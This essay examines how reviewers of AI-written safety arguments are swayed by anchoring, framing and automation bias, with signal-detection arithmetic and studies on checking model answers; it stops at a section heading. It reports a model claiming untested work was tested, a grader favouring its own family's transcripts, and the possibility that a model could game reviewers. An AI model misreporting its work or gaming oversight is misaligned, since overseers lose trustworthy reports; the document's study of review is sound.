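# Debiasing Procedures for Reviewers of Safety Arguments Written by AI Models

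## Safety arguments written by models and how to score a review

A safety argument is a written case, with claims and evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. The reviewer who must accept or reject it may be an engineer at the company that built the system, an outside auditor, a government official or, in 2026, another AI model. Readers of a well-made argument tend to think about the harms and figures it includes, and much less about what the writer left out. Researchers who study judgment have devised debiasing procedures, which are steps added to a judgment task to reduce a known systematic error like this one. In a simple one, the reader writes down why the conclusion might be wrong before giving a verdict.

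It is mostly unknown whether such procedures help when an AI model wrote the argument. Almost none of the experiments used real safety arguments, so applying the results means inferring from other tasks. This requires a clear idea of what a good review is, because a procedure can easily make reviewers slower and less confident without making them better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

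### Safety arguments and safety cases

Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power write their safety arguments in a structured form called a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, for example that a model cannot perform some harmful task. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results or operating data. The argument, in the narrow sense, is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A full case has one top claim, which the writer breaks down into supporting claims until each rests on evidence. A safety argument written as persuasive prose without this structure is not a safety case.

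The form fits AI awkwardly, as Lee and colleagues explain. Traditional engineers write a specification first and then show that the system meets it. Developers of a large AI model find out what it can do after training it, and its behaviour shifts with prompts, tools and updates. So the evidence consists largely of tests that somebody chose. Developers can also run out of tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had exhausted most of its autonomy tests by February 2026 and judged the model's capabilities mainly from a survey of 16 staff members.

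Anthropic avoids the term "safety case". It called its 2025 pilot document a "risk report" to make clear that it was describing the risk as it stood, not claiming to have reached a level set in advance. That distinction is fair. But in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (roughly, models acting on aims that their developers did not intend) has eight numbered claims, which start with "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and lead up to an overall rating of the risk. A reviewer still has to accept or reject that chain much as if it were a safety case.

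The developer's own staff normally write the argument. Lee and colleagues sketch a system in which government bodies or accredited third parties would check it, but current review is more limited. For its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) asked for reviews from an internal stress-testing team and from METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. Six outsiders each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing that case, with little contact with the company. They warn in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can weaken a case that developers write about their own system. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in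 frontier AI safety cases* that the final decision may also lie with executives who have little technical background.

### What models have contributed so far

There is little public documentation of models writing safety arguments from start to finish. Anthropic publishes a good deal about how it uses its own models in safety work, but it presents its risk reports and system cards (the long documents that accompany a new model) as the company's work. It describes using Claude for narrower tasks: producing evidence, sifting it and reviewing the draft.

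For its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had investigator models run about 2,900 sessions to probe how Mythos 5 behaves in simulated situations. Mythos 5 itself was one of the two investigators, and an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored the results. Other Claude models summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated the summaries for anything surprising or worrying. Researchers also read many transcripts, but models selected much of what the researchers saw. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, raises the concern that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports evidence of a related bias, in that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when Anthropic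 told it that Claude had written them.

A reassuring conclusion can also rest on what a model did not flag. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in its filters and ran Claude Sonnet 5 over the human side of the conversations. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from tests that deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. That may be right, but the judgment holds only if Sonnet 5 missed very little among the 133 million exchanges.

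Claude has also reviewed the finished drafts. For the June card, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussion channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything important. Mythos Preview judged it fair and accurate, but mistakenly described itself as the model under assessment. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable, though slightly warmer in tone than the model's own list of candidate concerns merited. In August, according to The Next Web, Mythos 5 took 24 minutes to review the misalignment section of the risk report. It began by noting its own conflict of interest, then called the section candid and largely faithful but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published anyway. Mythos 5 also reviewed the September card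 favourably, with reservations about "selection rather than accuracy". For instance, the list of gaps in the company's testing left out some that staff had identified. Poor selection is harder for a reviewer to catch than inaccuracy, because a badly selective argument can consist entirely of true sentences.

Models may come to supply the probabilities too. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts gives estimates, considers the panel's reasons and revises. Barrett and colleagues propose a version that uses language models in place of the experts. Small errors in these estimates would matter. In a seven-component fragment of a safety case on cyber misuse, Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). With 98% for each, confidence in the fragment drops to about 87%.

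Coding agents also produce very small safety arguments all day. In the June card, Anthropic's list of Mythos 5's shortcomings includes a case where Claude reported a production release as healthy without sufficient verification, and another where it described work as tested end to end when it had not run the tests. A one-line status message like this is a safety claim from a model to a person who may not check it, even though it isn't a safety case.

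### The deployment example

The following sections use an invented example. A developer wants to use a model as an internal coding agent, which will read and change the company's own code in about 50,000 sessions a year. (Such use is ordinary. Anthropic described heavy internal use of Claude Opus 4.6 for coding in a risk report of February 2026.) The developer asks the model to write the safety argument. The resulting document is clear and well organised, and it gives three grounds: the model failed every test of the capabilities it would need to do serious damage, it has completed 3,000 sessions without harm, and its estimate of the chance of a serious incident is 0.5% a year.

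The document omits two facts. The tests gave the agent less time and fewer tools than it will have in real use, so its failure on them shows little about what it could do there. The 3,000 sessions were also easy and offered hardly any opportunity for harm. The argument is unsound even though every sentence in the document is true or at least sincere.

Even a reviewer who knows neither fact can find a large hole with some arithmetic. Suppose that each session carries the same independent chance *p* of harm. The chance of getting through 3,000 sessions without any is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time:

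(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a rough upper limit on the rate of harm, which for 3,000 sessions is 1 in 1,000. At 50,000 sessions a year, that rate would mean 50 harmful sessions a year. The clean run is consistent with any number from none to about 50, so it is less reassuring than "3,000 sessions without harm" sounds.

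The model's own estimate of a 0.5% yearly chance, spread over 50,000 sessions, comes to about 1 in 10 million per session. To support a rate that low from clean sessions alone, the developer would need roughly 30 million of them, which would take 600 years at the planned pace. The 0.5% must therefore have another source, but the model doesn't give one. The 1 in 1,000 bound also assumes that the trial sessions resemble future ones. Since the trial sessions were easier, the real bound is looser, and nobody can work out from the trial data how much looser.

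None of this is difficult, but a reviewer has to think of doing it, and several well-known biases make that less likely.

An anchor is a number or position that a reader sees early and that pulls their later judgments toward it. A reviewer who distrusts the 0.5% may settle on 1% or 2% and feel properly sceptical, when they should have asked what supports a figure of that size. AI reviewers have a similar problem. Anthropic found that Claude tended to produce a very similar review if it came across its own earlier reviews of system cards, so the company now asks it to avoid reading or anchoring on them.

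Framing is the selection of harms, tests, thresholds and comparisons that an argument presents to the reader. In the deployment example, "harm" means harm within a session, so a reader can finish the document without thinking about faulty code that causes trouble six months later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint about a real document in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition. Anthropic works through eight pathways to catastrophe, and he worries that readers will treat those examples as the only threats that matter.

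Confirmation bias means seeking and weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes. A reviewer who has used the agent happily for months will pay more attention to the sessions that went well and remember more of them. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with too little checking. It requires no prior opinion about the question, since the reviewer may just assume that a system that writes such good code has also done its calculations correctly. The two biases can occur together, but a procedure that helps with one may not help with the other. For example, asking reviewers for reasons against the conclusion may weaken a prior belief, but it doesn't ensure that they check the test logs.

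A reviewer who opens the logs and finds the shorter time limit has found a defeater, which is what safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference.

### Discrimination and criterion

Suppose a company trains its reviewers in a debiasing procedure, and afterwards they accept fewer unsound arguments. They may have become better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, or they may only have become stricter, in which case they would also reject more sound arguments.

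Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates a reviewer's discrimination from their criterion. It assumes that each argument leaves the reviewer with an impression of how sound it is. Sound arguments leave a stronger impression on average, but they overlap with unsound ones. The reviewer accepts any argument whose impression is above some threshold. Discrimination is how far apart the two groups lie, and so how well the reviewer tells them apart. The criterion is the threshold, or how much support the reviewer demands before accepting an argument, regardless of discrimination.

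The usual measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = *z*(share of sound arguments accepted) − *z*(share of unsound arguments accepted)

Here *z* turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(90%) is about 1.28 and *z*(31%) is about −0.50. A reviewer who accepts sound and unsound arguments equally often has a d′ of zero. A common measure of the criterion, *c*, is minus the average of the same two *z* values. It is negative for a reviewer who leans toward accepting and positive for one who leans toward rejecting. Both measures assume, more for convenience than from evidence about reviewers, that the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width.

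The table compares three reviewers, each with 100 arguments of which 80 are sound and 20 unsound. Fractions of an argument are averages.

| Reviewer | Sound accepted | Unsound accepted | d′ | *c* | Unsound share of all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% (72) | 60% (12) | 1.03 | −0.77 | 12 of 84, or 14.3% |
| Suspicious | 70% (56) | 31% (6.2) | 1.02 | −0.01 | 6.2 of 62.2, or 10.0% |
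| Discerning | 90% (72) | 31% (6.2) | 1.78 | −0.39 | 6.2 of 78.2, or 7.9% |

The lenient and suspicious reviewers have the same d′, apart from rounding, so neither is better at judging arguments. Replacing the lenient reviewer with the suspicious one cuts the unsound share of accepted arguments from 14.3% to 10.0%, but the suspicious reviewer also rejects 16 more sound arguments. The discerning reviewer accepts as few unsound arguments as the suspicious one without rejecting those additional sound arguments.

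Suspicion can still be worthwhile. The suspicious reviewer rejects 5.8 more unsound arguments than the lenient one but also 16 more sound ones, so suspicion is better if accepting an unsound argument is more than about 2.8 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. That threshold seems low for a system that could do serious damage. But a company can make its reviewers more suspicious without a debiasing procedure, by telling them to demand more evidence. A procedure is worth the hours it takes only if it raises d′, or at least shifts the criterion more reliably than an instruction would.

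Many experiments report percentage correct, which mixes the two quantities. If 80 of 100 arguments are sound, the lenient reviewer is right 80% of the time, the suspicious one about 70% and the discerning one about 86%. Someone who accepts every argument unread also scores 80%. If 50 are sound and 50 unsound, the lenient reviewer drops to 65% while the suspicious one stays at about 70%, so their order reverses although neither reviewer has changed. An experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers can therefore make a reviewer who is merely more suspicious look like a better judge.

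The same arithmetic shows how little anyone can conclude from Claude's reviews of Anthropic's drafts. The verdicts in June, August and September 2026 were all broadly favourable, and a reviewer that approved every draft would have given the same ones. The specific criticisms are some evidence that Claude can spot flaws, particularly those in August, which Anthropic accepted. But to estimate d′, someone would have to plant serious omissions in some of the drafts and see whether Claude's verdict changed.

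### What an experiment has to show

One question for every procedure in the later sections is whether it makes reviewers more accurate or only less confident. Suppose reviewers of the deployment example start out 90% sure that the agent is safe, and after some exercise they are 70% sure and still approve it. If about 70% of such arguments are sound, their confidence is now more accurate, which helps anyone who uses those percentages later, but the agent is still deployed. If the company requires 80% confidence for approval, the exercise does block the agent, but it does so by changing the criterion, so it also blocks every sound argument that slips below 80%.

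A result also depends on the baseline. Reviewers who spend half an hour imagining how the deployment might fail will probably find more problems than reviewers who get no extra time. It is more useful to compare them with reviewers who spend the same half hour on the document or the test logs. Sample size also matters. With only 20 unsound arguments in a trial, an acceptance rate of 60% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so even the gap between the lenient and the discerning reviewer would be hard to distinguish from chance.

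A reviewer's score also depends on the answer key. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assessed the safety of its own conversations right after each response. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That gives a d′ of about 3.1, much higher than anyone's in the table. But because the answer key was the other classifier's judgment, this d′ measures agreement with that classifier, and misuse that both of them miss doesn't lower it. Debiasing experiments mostly avoid this problem by using questions with known answers, but that makes them less like real safety arguments, where often nobody knows the answer until something goes wrong.

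That distance raises the problem of transfer, which is whether a procedure still works when the task, setting or people change, or after time has passed. An exercise that makes students less overconfident about quiz questions in an afternoon's experiment may not make them better at reading capability tests, and they may not still be doing it a year later with a release date approaching. When a model writes the argument, its developer could also train or prompt it against whatever procedure the reviewers use, so that the document already contains a tidy list of reasons it might be wrong, none of which would weaken its conclusion.

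## How a model's framing moves its reviewers

In the deployment example, the 0.5% yearly chance of a serious incident is an anchor, and the choice of harms and tests is a framing. Psychologists have studied anchoring for fifty years and know roughly how strongly a stated number shifts people's estimates, though they still disagree about why. The evidence on framing by AI models is newer and more limited. Most of it comes from experiments in which people decide whether to accept a model's answer.

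### Why a stated number sticks

In a typical anchoring experiment, a researcher asks people whether some quantity is above or below a given number, then asks them to estimate it. People given a high number make higher estimates than people given a low one, even if they have good reason to think the number is arbitrary.

The older explanation is insufficient adjustment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1974. People start at the anchor, move toward more plausible values and stop too early. Suppose a reviewer would believe any yearly risk between 2% and 20%. If the document gives 0.5%, the reviewer moves up and stops at 2%, but if it gives 40%, the reviewer moves down and stops at 20%.

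The main rival explanation is selective accessibility, which Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack developed in the 1990s. On this account, comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, and those facts then dominate the estimate. Our reviewer wonders whether 0.5% could be right, and remembers the uneventful sessions and the colleague who checks every release. The resulting estimate may be a fair summary of those facts, but the anchor helped select them.

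The two accounts suggest different remedies. More time should help if people stop adjusting too early. It may not help if the anchor affects which facts come to mind, because a reviewer could spend the extra time collecting more facts that fit the anchor.

In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, published at the end of 2025, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested the first account. They formalized it as a model in which people adjust in one direction, away from the anchor, so giving them less time should keep their estimates closer to it. Across four studies with 898 people in total, they could not confirm this prediction. They recommend discarding the current version of the model, but still think some other adjustment model is the most promising way forward.

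I would put less weight on two of the four studies, if only because anchoring itself vanished in them.

Both replaced the usual typed estimate with a visual scale or a choice between two options so that people could answer faster, and time pressure can't change anchoring if there is none. Selective accessibility isn't much better supported. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Adam Harris and others that reports failures to replicate one of the key results behind that account. So a review procedure that sounds sensible because it fits one of the two accounts still needs a direct test.

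### How strong the pull is

The anchoring effect is better established than its explanations. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, pools 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. For these comparisons, Hedges' *g* is 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. Hedges' *g* is the difference between the two groups' average estimates, divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a small correction for small samples. If the estimates are normally distributed, a random person from the high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than a random person from the low-anchor group about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no anchoring.

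Journals prefer striking results, which inflates averages like this one. The meta-analysis found extensive publication bias, but the effect stayed large after correcting for it. An earlier preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, described the reduction from correcting for bias as small.

The effect varied a lot between experiments, however. About 94% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the average of 0.825 is not a reliable forecast for a safety review. Anchoring was weaker, or absent, when people happened to see the number without comparing anything to it. It was also weaker when the number came from a different dimension (a length before a judgment of price, for example) or from a random process, and when the experiment included a debiasing intervention. The effect also depended on whether people could tell from the anchor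 which direction to adjust in.

It is less clear whether paying people for accuracy reduces anchoring. Payment was associated with weaker anchoring in the pooled studies, but not in the preprint's own preregistered study of 1,968 people. Knowledge of the subject did make a difference in that study.

Little of this protects the reviewer in the deployment example. The 0.5% is on the same scale as the reviewer's judgment, it doesn't look random, and few people know the incident rates of coding agents well enough to have their own figure. A company also can't easily pick reviewers who resist anchors. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that existing measures of susceptibility are unreliable.

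The numbers in these experiments were arbitrary, so any movement toward them was a mistake, but a model's estimate may contain information about the risk. If it does, the reviewer should move toward it, by an amount that depends on how good the model's past estimates have been. To find out whether reviewers move too far, a researcher would need model estimates whose accuracy is known, and would compare how far people shift toward the accurate and inaccurate ones.

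### Numbers and framings

Deleting the number is a simple way to separate the anchor from the framing. Without the 0.5%, the deployment document would still direct its reader to the same harms and tests. Much of a safety reviewer's job is deciding which questions to ask. Anchoring experiments provide little evidence about how framing affects that choice, because the researcher has already fixed the question and the participant only supplies a value.

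The closest experiment, in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), had 752 people play hiring managers who screened candidates with a language model's help. Each candidate had ratings for education, experience and personality fit. Personality fit stood for what a manager learns by meeting the candidate, so only the human knew it. It also had the largest weight in the formula that generated the true hiring outcomes (1.5, against 1.2 for experience and 1 for education). As the title reports, showing people the model's reasoning raised their trust and crowded out the knowledge that only they had.

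That is quite close to what worries people about framing. The model's reasoning didn't need to contain anything false. It covered some of the relevant considerations, and the participant gave less weight to the one it left out, even though that one was on the screen. The reviewer in the deployment example is in a worse position, because they would have to search the test logs to find the shortened time limit.

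### Twenty minutes of checking

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who check a model's answer catch its mistakes. The extended version (2025) gives more detail.

Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing an encouraging 2022 study, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues had found that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman's team thought that cross-examining the model had helped. But on factual questions, Recchia's team found that the conversations behind correct answers were shorter, averaging 4.5 human turns, against 5.6 for incorrect ones. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Reading-comprehension questions showed no such relationship.

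Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so this doesn't show that cross-examination did harm. It does fit a much simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows 30% of the answers, and the model gets 75% right both on those questions and on the rest. The pair then scores 30% + 0.7 × 75% = 82.5%, which beats the model even though nobody evaluated an argument. The advantage comes entirely from facts that the person knows and the model doesn't, so it shrinks as models learn more.

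The second part was an experiment with 192 people recruited online. Each answered four two-option questions, one each from contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they gave a probability, talked to a model, and then gave a second probability. For every participant, the model's own answer was right on three questions and wrong on one. Half of the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

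People started at 55% accuracy and finished at 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model. The published figures allow a rough estimate of d′. Participants answered correctly on about 82% of the questions where the model was right and on 72 of the 192 where it was wrong. If every error on those 192 counts as accepting the model's answer, they accepted 62.5% of its wrong answers, which gives a d′ of about 0.6, compared with 1.03 for the lenient reviewer in the table above. Some of that 0.6 was luck, because in 20 of the 72 successes the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation.

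Reading both arguments made people more cautious. The average shift toward the model's answer would take someone from 50% to about 83% without the arguments, and to about 74% with them. In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, with no matching loss when it was right. This looks more like an improved ability to tell right answers from wrong ones than a general distrust of the model. But the overall difference in accuracy, 73% against 69%, was not significant, and the group with both arguments gave slightly worse probability estimates. People who trusted the model more had an advantage on that measure because the model was usually right.

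The third part is the most relevant to safety reviews, because the participants had time and outside sources. The team hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability before and after reading the model's answer and argument, then a final one after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. This set-up is called open consultancy, because the model argues for the answer it has chosen.

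After the research, people were more confident in the model's answer than before, including when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research had some value. Their final accuracy was 74%, about what they would have got by accepting every answer without reading it.

It can be reasonable to become more confident in a single answer after a search finds no problem with it. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes 40% of its wrong answers while never casting doubt on a right one. A search that finds nothing should then raise your confidence from 75% to about 83%. But when the search exposes a wrong answer, your confidence should fall to zero, so your average confidence across all the wrong answers should be about 50%. Someone who correctly judges how much their searches reveal will, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers. These participants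 gained confidence in them, which suggests that they put far too much weight on searches that found nothing. One of them wrote: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Half of the freelancers also got a list of six research questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer. This resembles, on a small scale, reviewers using a developer's model to decide where to look. The lists didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. In the first wave of 67 people, the group with the lists did significantly worse. That disadvantage disappeared in the second wave, when the team paid a bonus for correct answers and changed some instructions. The second wave had only 39 people, so it is hard to know why.

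Domain experts looked at the lists for the twelve questions that the model had got wrong. They thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer, and only 55% of those the model had marked as high priority. For example, in one list from the extended version, for a translation into Lojban, the two high-priority questions are about the meaning of two words that the model had already translated in its argument. The fifth question, marked low priority, is about a possibility that the model seemed to have overlooked. Someone who works down such a list will mostly check what is already in the argument.

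Ten more people did the task with web search and no AI help. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points against 4 for people who saw only the model's answer. Two of the ten beat all 106 participants in the main study, and two did worse than nearly all of them. The group is tiny, and the team did not randomly assign people to it. Still, if the model's answer makes reviewers more alike, a second and third reviewer who have read the same document add less than they appear to.

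These experiments used old models. Participants in the 192-person study talked to a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and the answers in the main study came from a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models would get many more of the questions right, so people who defer to them would be right more often, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch. Many of the successful participants in the 192-person study got the model to contradict itself, and Recchia and colleagues warn that this would fail against a model that makes consistent errors or deceives competently. The participants were also laypeople working on specialist questions. An engineer reading test logs from their own company could well do better, but nobody has tested this.

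### The same recommendation with and without reasons

Everyone in the main study by Recchia's team saw the model's answer together with its argument, so the results can't show how much of the influence came from the argument. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) separates the two in a field experiment with MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures. In the experiment, 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 innovation proposals submitted to a global health competition. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each one. The team randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, and the recommendation with a written rationale.

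Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission. Adding a rationale did not change this effect when GPT-4 gave objective grounds, such as a missing requirement. When the grounds were subjective, evaluators followed recommendations with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than those without one. Experts were as susceptible as everyone else. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions and attributes the extra agreement to how persuasive the rationale was and how consistent it was across criteria.

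The 2025 conference version reports that AI recommendations led to better screening decisions than unaided work, and that adding rationales made no further difference. The newer version is less favourable to rationales. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology firm's summary of the same research, adds that the benchmark was the judgment of four human experts. Evaluators agreed with the model about 75% of the time in both AI conditions, compared with 54% when they worked alone.

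The rationales reduced false positives (passing a submission that the experts would have failed) and substantially increased false negatives (failing one that they would have passed). Neither account gives the rates, so d′ can't be calculated. A shift in criterion would produce this pattern. The team's explanation is that people stopped checking, and Wright quotes them on rationales "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

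The experiment doesn't quite support the conclusion that a model's prose will persuade safety reviewers to approve things. The rationales had extra influence when GPT-4 recommended *failing* a submission on subjective grounds, but the 2025 draft found no difference between the two AI conditions when GPT-4 recommended a pass, and a safety argument is a case for a pass. Rejecting a proposal is also the cautious choice when screening innovations, and people may accept a persuasive reason to be cautious more easily than a persuasive reason to take a risk. The benchmark was expert opinion, and some of the rejected ideas might have failed anyway.

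*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) varied how persuasive a model's explanations were in a large classification experiment. The explanations made people rely on the model more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. However persuasive they were, they did not meaningfully change accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone.

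*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a clear benefit from explanations on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw the model's explanations got 72.5% right, against 48.5% for people who saw only its predictions. The model alone got 60%. The people who saw explanations agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct answers and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong. Calculated as before, these rates give a d′ of at least 1.2, about double that of the 192-person experiment, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

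A plausible reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so the reader can check each step of the explanation against the passage. Someone judging a point of surgery or the promise of a health venture mostly can't do this. In a safety argument, only some claims can be checked from the text. A reviewer can see that 3,000 clean sessions don't support a rate of 1 in 10 million, and a written argument may make that easier by setting out the figures. But even a careful reading won't reveal that the test sessions were easy.

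*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) concludes that organisations screening proposals should withhold the model's rationales altogether. A safety review can't do this because the rationale is what the reviewer is assessing, but a company could still decide when the reviewer sees it.

How a model was trained also affects how it influences reviewers. Training on human approval can make a model's outputs more convincing without making them more correct. Training can also make explanations more useful, at least where researchers know the right answers. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. Without help, they were right 50.2% of the time, which is about chance. Five ordinary kinds of explanation improved their accuracy on human-written texts, but none raised it above 50% on AI-written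 ones. Explanations tuned using a simulator of human decisions, which was trained on real people's choices, brought overall accuracy to 63.8%.

The same team also tried a language model in place of the human participants. The model was right 76.4% of the time with the untuned explanations, while people given the same explanations were close to chance. The team suspects that the model could already recognise AI-written text and didn't need the explanations. A developer who tests a safety argument on AI readers could similarly mistake their correct verdicts for evidence that the document would help a person reach one.

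## Considering the opposite

The freelancers who spent 20 minutes researching each of a model's answers became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. Considering the opposite is meant to counter this kind of one-sided thinking. Before giving a verdict, the reviewer writes down specific reasons why the conclusion might be wrong. If the document contains a number, the reviewer writes down why the true value might be higher or lower. This takes a few minutes and needs no training.

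### Why "be fair" is not enough

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared the procedure with telling people to be unbiased, which is easy to confuse with it. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies with opposing results on whether it deters murder. People in this situation tend to find more fault with the study they disagree with and come away more convinced of their original view. The researchers told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

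The question about the opposite result reduced the bias, but the instruction to be unbiased did not. Considering the opposite also worked better in a second experiment, on how people test their first impressions of someone's personality. One plausible reason is that most people think they are already being fair, so an instruction to be fair gives them nothing new to do.

Motivation may still matter. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) cites an experiment in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others, and to have them compared with experts' judgments, showed no bias in weighing the evidence, although nobody had told them to consider the opposite. Safety reviewers often have to justify their verdicts, so they may start out somewhat less biased than students in a laboratory, and the procedure may help them less.

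Considering the opposite differs from listing pros and cons because the reviewer looks only for reasons against the conclusion. In the first experiment in *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people wrote reasons for and against both possible answers to general-knowledge questions, which made their confidence more realistic. In the second, people chose an answer before giving any reasons. Writing a reason against that answer made their confidence more realistic, but writing a reason for it made no difference, presumably because they had already thought of some. A reader of a safety argument has just read several pages of reasons for its conclusion, so half of a balanced list would repeat what the document already supplies.

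### Car experts and an old Opel

According to the theory of selective accessibility, an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. If so, people who also think of facts that don't fit should base their estimates on a more balanced set. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tested this remedy in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* on 60 male mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years in the trade.

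An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to their workplaces and asked what it was worth, supposedly to decide whether to repair a dent. He mentioned his own guess, which was 5,000 German marks for half of the experts and 2,800 for the rest. With half of each group, he added that a friend thought this price was too high (or too low) and asked: "What would you say argues against this price?" Then he asked for an estimate. The averages, in marks, were:

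| Price suggested | No reasons requested | Reasons against requested |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap between estimates | 1,043 | 347 |

Asking for reasons cut the gap by two thirds. The study had only 15 men in each cell and a *p*-value of about 0.04, so the true reduction could be much smaller. The experts who gave reasons had also heard the friend's opinion, and some may just have moved toward it.

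Reducing anchoring does not necessarily improve accuracy. An independent expert thought that a dealer would pay 3,300 marks for the car and sell it for 4,500. Giving reasons lowered the high-anchor group's average estimate from 3,563 marks to 3,130. This brought the average slightly closer to the dealer's buying price (170 marks away instead of 263) but took it further from the selling price (1,370 marks away instead of 937).

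In a second study, 31 students estimated the chances of two political events, one of which was Chancellor Helmut Kohl's re-election. They first saw an anchor of 20% or 80%, supposedly chosen at random. Some then listed three reasons why the event would happen, and others listed three reasons why it wouldn't. Listing reasons for the event raised estimates and listing reasons against it lowered them, regardless of the anchor, but the gap between the two anchors did not shrink significantly. Students who saw 80% and listed reasons against the event gave lower estimates, on average, than students who saw 20% and listed reasons for it. The groups were tiny, so that reversal may be due to chance. Still, nothing in the procedure keeps people from overcorrecting or undercorrecting, and Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge in a note that it can distort a judgment that was accurate to begin with.

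If reviewers can produce two reasons against any argument, and those reasons always lower their confidence by the same amount, the exercise makes them stricter but no better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. They get better at this only if good reasons are easier to find against unsound arguments than against sound ones.

The car study offers some evidence that this can happen. The experts gave an average of 2.67 reasons against the high price and 1.33 against the low one. Mussweiler and Strack think the experts found little to say against the low price, 2,800 marks, because it seemed about right to them. Among the experts who heard the high price, those who gave more reasons tended to give lower estimates, though the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.39). Experts who know what such cars sell for can evidently tell a strange price from an ordinary one by how many reasons they can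 find against it.

### Which alternative to consider

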